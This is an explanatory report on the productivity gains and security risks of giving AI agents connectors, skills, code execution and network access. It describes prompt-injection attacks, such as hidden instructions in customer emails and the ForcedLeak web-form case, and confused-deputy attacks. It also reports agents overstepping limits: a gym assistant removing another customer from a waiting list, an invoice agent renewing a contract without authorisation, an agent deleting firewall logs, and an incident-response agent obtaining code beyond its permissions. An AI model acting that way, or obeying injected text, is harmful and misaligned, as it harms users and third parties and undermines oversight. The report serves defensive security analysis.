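# Productivity and security when AI agents get network, business-software and code-execution access

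## The access an AI agent is given and how it goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal someone set. The model itself only produces text, which other software reads and acts on, for example by searching a database or sending an email. Companies use agents for support tickets, invoices and programming, and give them access to mailboxes, files and customer systems for this work.

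The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, defines an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, gives a shorter definition: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop is the part that matters for security. A tool returns a result, the model reads it and picks the next action, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer. Because nobody writes the sequence down beforehand, agents are useful for untidy work, and nobody can list in advance everything an agent will do.

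The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, context and tools, and carries out the actions it requests. It may run on an employee's laptop, a company server or a provider's cloud. OpenAI, which sells agents, notes in its guide for security leaders, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), that a harness does not by itself isolate anything. Isolation depends on where the agent runs and on the controls around it.

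### Four kinds of access

An organisation can grant an agent four kinds of access, more or less independently of each other.

A connector is an authorised link through which an agent reads or acts in another application, such as email, file storage or a customer database. The connectors provided by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, run on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to discover and call connectors and other tools. Anthropic's *Connectors overview* describes MCP as an open standard created by the company. An agent normally has the same permissions as its user, and Anthropic tells customers that Claude cannot reach a file through a connector if the user cannot open that file in the source system. A custom connector with a shared credential can reach whatever that credential can, regardless of the user's own permissions. Administrators can allow each action without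 approval, require approval for it or block it.

A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. In the open Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions and, optionally, code, templates and reference material.

Code execution lets the agent write and run programs. The code usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes, credentials and networks it can reach.

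Network access determines what traffic, called egress, can leave the environment where the agent runs. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* describes settings that range from no outside traffic, to sites that distribute software packages, to an allowlist of permitted destinations, to nearly the whole internet. Anthropic warns that connectors can still communicate with the outside whatever the egress setting, so turning egress off does not fully isolate the agent.

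### One request, step by step

Suppose a support worker at an online retailer opens a customer's record and types "summarise this customer's complaints and draft a reply". The harness sends the model a single text containing the retailer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the worker's request. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured text containing a tool's name and the values to pass to it. This call searches the customer database. The harness runs the search through a connector, under the worker's own permissions, and adds the results to the text. They are eleven emails and a spreadsheet of charges the customer disputes.

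The model processes the longer text and makes its next request. The retailer has a skill for complaint replies, so the harness loads it, adding its rules on tone and refund limits to the text. The model then writes a few lines of code to total the disputed charges in the spreadsheet, and the harness runs them in the sandbox, which requires code-execution access. One complaint concerns a late parcel, so the program fetches the courier's public notice about delays, which requires network access. The model then writes its summary for the worker and uses the email connector to save a reply in the drafts folder. The worker reads the draft and sends it.

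The worker could have gotten a summary without granting any access, by pasting the eleven emails into a chat window. Each grant saved the worker a chore, but it also opened a way for material to get into the text that steers the model, or a way for material to get out. The customer wrote the emails, the courier wrote the notice, and somebody, perhaps outside the company, wrote the skill.

### Between an employee and a program

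OpenAI uses the example of an invoice to show how an agent differs from employees and conventional software, both of which security teams have long experience with. An employee compares the invoice with the purchase order and the vendor's record, and reports anything unusual to someone senior. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent can interpret the invoice and related correspondence, choose among its tools and adapt when information is missing.

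In OpenAI's example, the agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. It may infer that renewing the subscription is part of processing invoices, and attempt the payment. Each check could pass, because the company may already permit that vendor and that amount. But a renewal is a contract with legal consequences, and nobody authorised the agent to enter into one. An employee would have recognised a new commitment and escalated it, while a rule-based program would have stopped because it had no rule for the renewal.

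The example is hypothetical, but ordinary access control has the same gap. It checks whether an account may make a payment, and seldom whether the payment is part of the current task. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to the task and require independent approval for any new commitment.

The invoice agent is at least trying to do its user's work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts security risks by whether they start with a user who directs the agent to do something harmful, the model's own behaviour, or an outside attacker. Companies had careless and malicious staff long before they had agents, but outside manipulation of the model and the model's own mistakes are newer problems that need different remedies.

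### Manipulation: prompt injection

Untrusted content is anything an agent reads that an outsider could have written or altered. *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), by Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, counts outside email, the open web, third-party documents and public code repositories. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such content to make the agent serve the attacker instead of the user. In the retailer's case, one of the eleven emails might contain an instruction, invisible to the support worker, to copy another customer's details into the reply. Vetting the connector does not help with this because, as Anthropic notes, auditing a connector doesn't audit the data that comes through it.

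Prompt injection works because a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into something like a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the input so that the database can never interpret the input as an instruction. A language model has no equivalent way to keep them apart. It receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a sentence in it telling the model to approve it, the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's sentence are both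 tokens in the same sequence.

Developers put labels around the user's words, the model's own reasoning and the results of tools, and they train models to treat tool results as information without authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well these labels work inside the model. They trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations, using identical web text that differed only in the label around it, so the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. They then ran the classifiers on an ordinary conversation about gardening in one of OpenAI's open-weight models. For passages in the style of the model's reasoning, the classifiers gave an average probability of 85% that the text was reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when every label was removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words.

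The model therefore judged what a passage was largely by its style, which an attacker controls. The gardening test was a single conversation, but Ye and colleagues also examined 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where they measured the most.

It is harder to establish how often injection succeeds against a well-defended product. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. For Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since followed, Anthropic reports a rate of roughly 0.1% on single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. These are a vendor's figures for its own model, though the rise with repeated attempts reflects poorly on that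 model. Ye and colleagues distrust such low scores in general. They cite earlier work in which human testers reached a 100% success rate against models with near-perfect benchmark results, and suspect that models have memorised familiar attacks without learning to tell who is speaking.

David C expects that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that someone without those privileges can trick into using them. The practical advice is therefore to assume the attack will sometimes work and to estimate the damage as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. An email containing injected instructions can do little through an agent that holds no other customer's data, but a great deal through one that has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate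 with the outside.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also do damage without being attacked, because it misreads what a person wanted or reaches the goal in a way the person would have forbidden. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber-security counterparts, warns that ambiguous tasks lead agents to misinterpret intent. Agents may also find loopholes that technically achieve an objective but defeat its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts.

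In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), relaying a report by ABC News, described a real case in which an AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the user had asked the assistant to move him up the list, and the booking system had no safeguard to stop one customer from cancelling another's place.

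The directorate treats this as specification gaming, which fits better than a plain misunderstanding because removing someone else from a waiting list does move the user up it. The user gave no rule against removing strangers because a person would not have needed one. The account rests on press reports about one consumer, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is. In the reported case, the agent harmed someone who had no dealings with it, and the service lacked a check that had perhaps never mattered while only people used it.

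Better models may not solve this problem. Anthropic finds that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A filter for hidden instructions would not have caught the gym assistant either, because there were none. Limits on access work whatever the cause. If a password never enters the sandbox, code in the sandbox cannot leak it, whether the attempt results from an attacker, a careless user or a workaround the model found.

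### How much harm is possible

The blast radius is the harm an agent could still do with all enforced controls in place. Clinton estimates it by multiplying scope (from one file to the whole organisation) by severity (from an annoyance to a true incident). OpenAI uses "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. Both measures count only enforced controls. A standing instruction never to email outsiders influences what the model tends to do, but removing the send action from its tools prevents it from sending email through that connector.

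The table shows how the measures change for the retailer's agent, assuming it has only its connectors, with no code execution or network access.

| What the connectors allow | Maximum completed effect |
|---|---|
| Read this customer's cases, save a draft | A wrong or manipulated draft waits for the worker |
| Read every customer's cases, save a draft | A draft containing other customers' records waits for the worker |
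| Read every customer's cases, send the reply | Other customers' records reach an outsider |

Permission to send adds only one action, but it turns a bad draft into a disclosure that nobody can take back. The first two rows differ less in the worst effect the agent can complete, since a person still has to press send. However, the second row puts every customer's records at risk instead of one customer's, and the worker may overlook a stray line in a long reply. OpenAI says of an almost identical agent that approving the outgoing message does not undo the sensitive read or prevent disclosure by another permitted path.

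The access that makes an agent useful also determines how much harm it can do. An agent that can only read one record and save a draft is fairly safe, but it saves its user only a little typing. One that can search every system, run code and write to customers can take over whole tasks, but it can also do much more harm when it fails. Refusing access is risky too, because employees may turn to shadow adoption, the use of AI tools or connections that their organisation has not approved and cannot see.

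## What wider access gains, and what refusing it costs

A person using a chatbot without access has to find the material the model needs and then act on its answer. Access raises output because an agent can do part of both jobs itself and run longer without interruption.

### How access raises output

Supplying an AI tool with what it needs takes more time than people notice. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) reports on a survey of 6,000 digital workers in the US, the UK and Australia, who said AI saved them about 11 hours a week on average. They also spent more than six hours a week checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. Paul Leonardi, a co-author of the survey, also attributes lost time to the effort of collecting the right files and documents. Glean, which sponsors the institute behind the survey, sells a search tool for companies'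 internal information, so a finding that people lose time hunting for files suits its business.

Connectors let an agent collect information from different programs itself. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes an assistant that Sapio Sciences built into its laboratory notebook software. It began as a chat box that only answered questions about that software. Once Sapio linked it to Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a single instruction was enough to pull files from email, query the notebook and produce a report.

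Kumari reports in *Google study finds workplace AI acting more as assistant than replacement* that Google examined nearly 15 million interactions with its AI products and found that fewer than 10% handed over a whole task. Lack of access may explain part of this. A chatbot can tell a support worker how to issue a refund, but the worker still has to open the billing system and issue it. Google's data doesn't show whether people were unable to delegate whole tasks or preferred not to.

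*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, gives a reason for caution. It found that AI made people faster and improved their grades from expert assessors, but the gains were much larger on tasks that did not require several outside actions and tools. AI therefore helped least with the work that access should help most. Perhaps the models of 2025 handled long sequences of actions badly, and newer ones handle them much better.

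The third gain is that agents don't have to wait for a person. An agent that needs approval for every command stops whenever its user is away. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left three finished code changes. The same engineer usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed. His team gives overnight agents tasks with a measurable score, so they can tell whether an attempt improved on the last one. Many office tasks have no such score, and an agent could spend a night going in the wrong direction.

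### Anthropic's figures for automatic approval

The most quoted productivity figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans. In this mode, a separate model called an action classifier checks each action the agent proposes and allows or blocks it, which replaces most requests for the user's approval.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode users on the Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging. Vorwerck adds that, across all Claude Code use, Claude works 9 times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

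The ninefold figure largely reflects the setting itself, since auto mode removes prompts and so lengthens the time between them, whether or not the agent does anything useful in that time. The 25% figure concerns output, but Anthropic reports no control group. When it published the figure, these customers had chosen auto mode themselves, and they probably differed from those who hadn't. Developers who write a lot of code meet the most prompts, so they have the most reason to switch. Their companies may also be better organised. Garner Health, a healthcare company that Vorwerck interviewed, runs auto mode inside a standardised development process with shared skills and monitoring, and any of these could also raise output.

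Users also choose which work to do in auto mode. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of it when working on live production infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. The Nuro engineer does the same when Claude reviews a colleague's code. Delicate work is therefore more often done with manual approval, and it would be slower under any setting. These differences probably make auto mode look better than it is, so the causal effect may well be positive but below 25%.

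Pull requests are also an imperfect unit of output, because one can be anything from a spelling fix to a rebuilt payment system. Vasilescu (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared open-source projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor with matched projects that did not. Adopters moved faster at first, but their code grew more complex over the longer term, which makes later changes harder.

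These figures are also weak evidence for wider access, because auto mode changes who approves an action without changing which systems the agent can reach. A company deciding whether to connect its customer database learns little from the figures.

### Experiments that vary tools or permissions

A better test would keep the model fixed and change only what the agent can access. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 do a version of this, mostly on benchmark tasks whose answers a program can check.

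*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, both with and without skills written by people. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but 12.6 in office work and 11.6 in software engineering, where models already know more of the procedures.

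The average probably overstates what an ordinary skill would add, because Li and colleagues excluded tasks from the benchmark if skills made no measurable difference on them. The quality of the skill also mattered a great deal. On three of the combinations, agents that wrote their own skills first scored 8.1 to 11.5 points below agents with no skills. Skills mainly supply know-how, so the experiment is better evidence about instructions than about access to company systems.

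More tools can make results worse. Song, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Help or Hurdle?*, gave six commercial models 30 sets of MCP tools, such as web search and Wikipedia lookup. Accuracy fell by 9.5% on average, and the models had to process 3.25 to 236.5 times as much input. Song and colleagues used existing tests of reading, reasoning and short programming, which seldom need outside information, and explicitly told the models to use the tools. The models are also now old. The result is a good reason not to connect every tool by default, but a poor guide to tasks that depend on a company's own records.

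Taking tools away may barely limit what an agent can do if it can still run code. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) compared coding agents that had their usual tools with agents that had only a code-execution tool. Pass rates differed by less than three points, while costs varied by 20–40%. In one step, the unrestricted agent made three separate lookups, while the restricted agent wrote one script that did all three.

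*Permission Denied* (2026) comes closest to a test of permissions. It put twelve pairings of model and harness under a stricter security policy, derived from the standards of the US agency NIST. All twelve completed fewer tasks and cost more per task. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate, 7.1 percentage points, but the largest rise in cost. Part of the drop in success is intended, because the policy blocks some tasks by design and the scoring counts these as failures. A company would want to know how many other tasks failed because of the policy, since those are the unintended losses.

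*Aletheia* (2026) offers a method that companies could adapt to test whether a task needs a given permission. It runs a coding agent on the task with every permission that its rules request, then again with one permission removed. The starting files, model settings, tools, instructions and budget stay the same. If the second run still produces a correct result, the task did not need that permission. Counting denied actions would overstate the harm from refusing access, because an agent may change its plan after a refusal and still finish the task.

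None of these experiments isolates how access to email, files or customer systems affects people's output at work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes the largest field experiment, a trial at the Chinese company Alibaba in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned workers either to supervise an AI agent or to work without one. The trial can therefore show the agent's overall effect, but not how much of it depended on any particular access permission.

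### Hours saved and profits

Without such an experiment, companies mostly rely on people's own reports of the time they save. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and academic partners, found that scientists report saving nearly 7 hours a week with AI. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that the survey covered 637 researchers in the US and the UK. Google sells AI, and nobody observed how long the work would have taken without it, so the scientists had to estimate.

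People can get such estimates badly wrong. In a controlled experiment by Becker and colleagues, which *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) summarises, 16 software developers worked on 246 tasks. They estimated that Cursor had made them 20% more productive, but they took 19% longer with it. *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that the agent had the limited capabilities of early 2025 and that developers used it interactively, so the slowdown probably does not describe today's agents. The gap of almost 40 points between the developers' estimate and the measured result is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

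Company accounts show smaller gains from AI than personal estimates do. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), an annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 80% of respondents thought AI had improved their own productivity. Only 37% attributed any effect on operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier, although the share of large organisations scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% over that year. According to Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA*, the survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. The same article describes a working paper based on nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69% of firms used AI and 89% reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years.

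These findings can all be true. The 37% is the share of companies that see any effect, so it could stay flat while the effect grew in companies that already had one. Respondents also gave opinions rather than audited accounts. Saved time becomes profit only if it goes into something the company can sell or no longer has to pay for. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists mostly put the time back into research, where they now report having a backlog of untested hypotheses and spending substantial time verifying AI output. An office could have a similar backlog if an agent drafted contracts faster than the legal department could read them.

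Access might close some of this gap, because an agent that completes the refund, instead of only advising on it, saves the worker a step. It could also widen the gap by sending more unfinished work to the same reviewers. McKinsey did not sort respondents by how much access their agents had, so its survey cannot show which happens. About 20% of respondents said running costs had constrained their use of AI, and agents that work through the night add to those costs.

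### What refusal costs

A company that refuses access gives up whatever these gains are worth. Clinton argues that it also risks losing control of the agents its employees use, because an employee whose request the security team refuses or takes months to answer still has a deadline and may connect an agent anyway. The company then has "zero telemetry and generally no off switch", meaning it has no record of what the agent did and usually cannot stop it. With an approved agent, it could have had both a record and a way to stop the agent.

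Clinton works for a company that gains when customers allow wider access, but the strength of the argument depends only on how often employees work around a refusal and what they do when that happens.

Delinea (2026) surveyed 2,250 employees outside IT, in eight countries, at organisations of at least 500 people that use AI, and found that 76% had bypassed the required approval process for using AI at some point. Most employees know they need formal approval, according to Help Net Security's report on the same survey, *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, so ignorance of the requirement does not explain the figure. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* reports that 48% always or regularly reach company data through AI without formal approval. This figure is more telling because the 76% includes people who skipped the process only once.

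Delinea sells access controls, so it benefits from a finding that employees ignore written policy. The figure also doesn't show that bans cause bypassing. Every organisation in the sample used AI, so none had banned it outright. In a parallel survey, 99.7% of IT leaders said they had a formal policy on AI access to data, which leaves almost no companies without rules to compare against. Testing Clinton's claim would require comparing companies that often refuse access with companies that seldom do, or measuring the same company before and after a ban.

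Other answers in Delinea's survey suggest that bypassing has several causes. Sixty percent of employees had felt pressured to use AI on sensitive data when they were unsure whether it was allowed. Such pressure can lead employees to bypass a generous policy as well as a strict one. Security teams face pressure too. In a separate March survey of IT decision-makers, Delinea (2026) found that 90% of organisations press those teams to loosen identity controls for AI.

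Unclear rules may also explain unapproved AI use. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 52% of employees admitted to using AI tools without approval, and 57% of knowledge workers found their company's AI policies unclear, hard to find or non-existent. Okta sells identity controls, so it has the same interest as Delinea. Clearer rules would help without requiring the company to grant any more access.

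Slow approval and poor tools explain the evidence at least as well as bans do. Clinton himself blames most shadow adoption on an approved path that is too slow. In a Sapio Sciences survey of 150 laboratory scientists, 45% used public AI tools through personal accounts. R&D World attributes this to frustration with their notebook software, although Sapio sells a replacement. At Gusto, repeated permission prompts were pushing engineers towards switching off the checks altogether. Anthropic's compliance staff, who are not engineers, build their own agents on an internal platform where the security team can see them. A company could copy that arrangement and still refuse the riskiest requests.

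The harm from refusing an agent depends on what the employee does next. Suppose the online retailer refuses its support worker an agent. The worker might paste the customer's eleven emails into a chatbot on a personal account. That sends personal data to a provider the retailer has not approved and leaves the retailer no record of it, but the chatbot cannot search the customer database or send a reply. If the worker instead links the work mailbox to a personal agent, an injected instruction could reach everything in that mailbox, without any of the retailer's limits. Pasting may well be safer than an approved agent with broad access, while a linked mailbox is almost certainly worse than an approved agent with narrow access. The 76% and 52% figures do not separate these two behaviors.

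## Connectors to business software

An approved agent's safety advantage over a personal agent linked to a work mailbox depends on how narrowly the company can limit the approved agent's access. In business software, agents get that access through connectors, and several checks take place between an administrator's decision and the agent's first action.

### How a connection works

Suppose the online retailer wants its support worker's agent to handle the worker's email. An administrator first enables the email connector for the organisation, and each employee then has to authorise their own account before their mailbox is connected. Anthropic describes this arrangement, as does OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026). Anthropic also lets an administrator authorise a connector once, so that everyone gets access when they first log in.

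When the worker connects the account, a browser window opens at the email provider's sign-in page. The provider lists the permissions, called scopes, that the agent's software is requesting, and the worker approves or refuses them. If the worker approves, the software receives an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to later requests as evidence of the approval. It never receives the password. This exchange follows OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act in another.

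The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the MCP standard, specifies how an agent's software gets a token for a connector. The software first contacts the connector's server without a token. The server rejects the request and replies with the address of the service that issues tokens and, ideally, the scopes the request needs. The software then sends the worker's browser to that service. Once the worker approves, the browser brings back a code, which the software exchanges for a token. The software must name the server it wants the token for, and a server must reject tokens issued for other servers. Otherwise, an attacker who stole a token for one server could try it on others.

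Each time the agent calls an action, such as searching the mailbox, the server checks that the token is valid, was meant for this server and has scopes that cover the action. If a scope is missing, the server returns its name and the software can ask the worker to approve a wider token. The new request should include the earlier scopes too, so the token's permissions tend to grow over a long task. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, explains that agents' tasks can run for a long time and need more privileges as new information turns up.

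When a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the software asks for every scope the server lists. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this on the grounds that general-purpose agents seldom know enough about an application to choose, while the user can decide on the consent screen. This relies heavily on a screen most people want to get past. The same document lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake, because anyone who steals the resulting token can use all of those scopes at once.

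### What the application checks

None of these checks tests whether an action is part of the agent's task, which is also why the invoice agent could try to renew a subscription. Google's list of Gmail scopes shows how coarse scopes can be.

| Gmail scope | What the token allows |
|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | See labels and headers, but not the body of a message |
| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings |
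| gmail.send | Send email |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send email |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send, but not delete permanently |

Gmail has no scope for drafts alone, so a token that lets the agent save a draft also lets it send one. If the retailer wants to allow only drafts, it has to impose that limit in the connector or the harness.

Suppose a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to send another customer's details to a stranger. Gmail accepts the agent's message because the token is valid, its scope covers sending, and the worker may write to anyone. The worker asked only for a reply to one customer about one set of complaints, but the request to Gmail doesn't include that limit. The customer database doesn't receive it either, so the agent can open any record, as the worker can.

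OpenAI proposes limiting an agent's credentials to its task. When someone gives an agent work, the company's systems would create a task token recording who asked, which agent is running and what the work is for. The agent's software would exchange the token for short-lived credentials, each valid for a particular resource and action. This would close the gap in principle. However, somebody has to turn "summarise this customer's complaints" into a list of records and actions before the agent starts, which is hard for untidy work. OpenAI proposes pausing for a new grant when the work goes beyond the original scope. The application also has to support permissions this specific, and the draft standards for agent authorisation are not yet settled.

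### Whose account the agent uses

An agent needs an account in each application it enters. Clinton describes a spectrum with service accounts at one end. A service account belongs to a program, does a single job with the fewest permissions possible and has no person attached. At the other end, an employee at a keyboard uses an agent under their own credentials and is accountable for the result. With delegated identity, in the middle, an agent acts in other systems under a particular person's credentials or permissions while that person isn't watching. Clinton thinks this makes accountability ambiguous.

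For example, if the agent in the retailer's mailbox sends the wrong customer's records overnight, the mailbox may show only that the worker sent them. Yet three people contributed: the worker who asked for a reply, the stranger who planted the instruction and the administrator who allowed the agent to send messages.

A service account has the opposite problem, because it identifies the agent but not the person the agent is working for. In Help Net Security's October 2026 interview *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Immuta's security chief Michael Scott points out that a log of a service account reading sensitive data doesn't show who authorised it or why. The problem gets worse when one agent hands part of a job to another. A useful record needs to include the person, the agent and the task together, as OpenAI also recommends.

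Anthropic's incident-response agent runs under a service account. Clinton reports that it could read production logs, which held no personal data, post in the company's Slack and draft a report after an incident. In November 2025 Anthropic moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause, noticed that no human had arrived and asked another agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the change before it went live.

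Clinton takes this as evidence that controls hold even when an agent does something new. The review did hold, but the agent obtained code by sending a Slack message, although its permissions had never included writing code. An agent can therefore cause more than its account's permissions suggest, particularly when it can message other agents.

Claude Tag is an Anthropic agent with its own credentials that a team shares in chat channels. Anthropic's *Connect Google Drive, Calendar, and Gmail* warns that anyone in a channel where the connector is on can ask Claude to read whatever its Google account can access. If an administrator connects their own account, the whole channel can read the administrator's mail. Anthropic advises using a dedicated account, which has no access until someone shares folders with it. By default, the first credential an administrator saves for a service is immediately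 on in every channel.

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that direct messages, unlike channels, run on the user's own account, and recommends them for tools that should never be in a channel. Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* objects that a channel's access stays fixed until someone changes it, and that nothing checks whether a particular action should go ahead for a particular user at that moment. Curity sells identity software, but its objection is sound for any channel whose members have different permissions.

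### Should an agent have all its user's access?

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that limiting an agent to what its user can reach is a safeguard. Scott argues that companies should go further and treat agents as lower-trust identities that don't inherit everything their users can access. His reasons are that an agent may find a route to its goal that nobody considered when granting the permissions, and may find connections between pieces of data that a person would overlook.

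A further reason is that people look at only a little of what they are allowed to see. The support worker may be allowed to open every customer's record, but opens perhaps thirty a day and has no reason to browse. The worker's limited time and curiosity have always provided some of the protection, and an agent that can search the whole database removes that protection.

Immuta sells data access controls, so Scott's conclusion suits his employer. His argument also doesn't settle who decides what access the agent should lose. Scott concedes that a security chief often doesn't know whether a dataset suits a given task, but that the data's owners do. A company that follows his advice would need those owners to make many small decisions, and its employees would have an agent that can't open some files they can open themselves. Those drawbacks are justified for payroll or medical records, but probably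 not for a folder of marketing copy.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone else. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrate the problem with a hypothetical procurement agent. To reduce friction, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to modify contracts and approve payments.

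No alert goes off, because the agent is authorised to do both. The logs show a trusted identity doing its normal work, which delays detection. The attacker only had to compromise the weakest tool connected to the agent, not the financial system itself. The agencies recommend checking authorisation at every request, issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when needed, and using separate agents for separate functions. Each measure brings back some of the friction the organisation wanted to remove.

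In another of the agencies' examples, which involves no break-in, an agent that installs security updates has broad write access to company devices. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, although the employee's do not.

Delegated identity would stop that employee, because the agent would have only the employee's permissions. It would not stop the hidden instruction in the customer's email, because the agent would be acting for a worker who is allowed to send messages. If an agent uses a service account with broad permissions, anyone who can give it instructions can misuse those permissions. Delegated identity removes that risk, but anyone who can get text in front of the agent can still misuse the permissions of the worker it acts for.

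Confusion can also arise when a user connects an account. Some MCP servers relay requests to another company's service and present the same identity to it for every program that connects. Once a user approves that identity, the service may leave a cookie in the user's browser and skip the consent page next time. An attacker can then register a program with the MCP server and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, the service detects the cookie and skips the consent page, and the attacker's program receives a code that it can exchange for access as that user. The Model Context Protocol guidance requires such servers to ask for consent separately for each program.

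### Trusted systems full of strangers' text

A connector to the company's own customer database can expose an agent to text written by outsiders, as a connector to the web does. It looks safer because the company controls who can log in, but the company doesn't control who writes what the database stores. Anyone with the address can put text into a mailbox, and any customer can put text into a support ticket.

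A web form is even easier for an attacker to reach. Salesforce, which sells customer databases, also offers Agentforce, a platform for building agents. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company publish a form and stores what visitors enter as sales leads. The security company Noma found a flaw there, which it named ForcedLeak, reported on 28 July 2025 and rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity (The Hacker News, 2025). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Noma showed that an attacker could put malicious instructions in the form. An agent that later processed the lead could leak customer data.

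SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* explains that the attack also relied on an expired web domain. Noma sells security for AI agents and had recently raised $100 million, so it gains from alarming findings, but Salesforce acknowledged the flaw and patched it. It told Salesforce Ben that the patches stop Agentforce agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. Visitors can still type anything into the form, and data can also leave through destinations a company has approved.

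Even systems that seem internal may contain text from outsiders. Clinton classes the incident-response agent's untrusted content as "none" because it reads only Anthropic's logs and chat. This may understate the risk, since server logs often record text that outsiders sent, such as the web addresses they requested. The agent's narrow permissions would limit the damage, but a company copying the design should check what its own logs contain.

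### Limiting a connector, and what users lose

The coarsest way to limit an agent's access is an allowlist of connectors. Clinton treats choosing connectors as choosing which data the agent can reach, and advises keeping connectors away from production systems. Users can't connect the agent to applications that aren't on the list, so they go back to copying and pasting. Anthropic lets employees request a missing connector, but on its Enterprise plans an owner has to turn this feature on first. If it stays off, employees can't use this official route and may look for an unofficial one.

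An allowlist in the approved product does not stop employees from linking a work mailbox to a personal agent. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes a restriction that blocks new connections between accounts on a company's email domain and ChatGPT workspaces outside the company. It does not affect employees who use the approved workspace. However, the company has to request the restriction, it covers only certain applications, and existing connections stay in place. Companies need separate blocks for other vendors' agents.

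Administrators can also restrict content inside a connector, regardless of the user's own permissions, which is a rough version of what Scott wants. In ChatGPT, they can block an entire shared drive in Google Drive, but not a single folder or file. If one folder in the support team's drive holds salary data, the retailer must expose the data to the agent, block the entire drive or move the folder. Moving the folder is the best option, and would be worth doing even without an agent.

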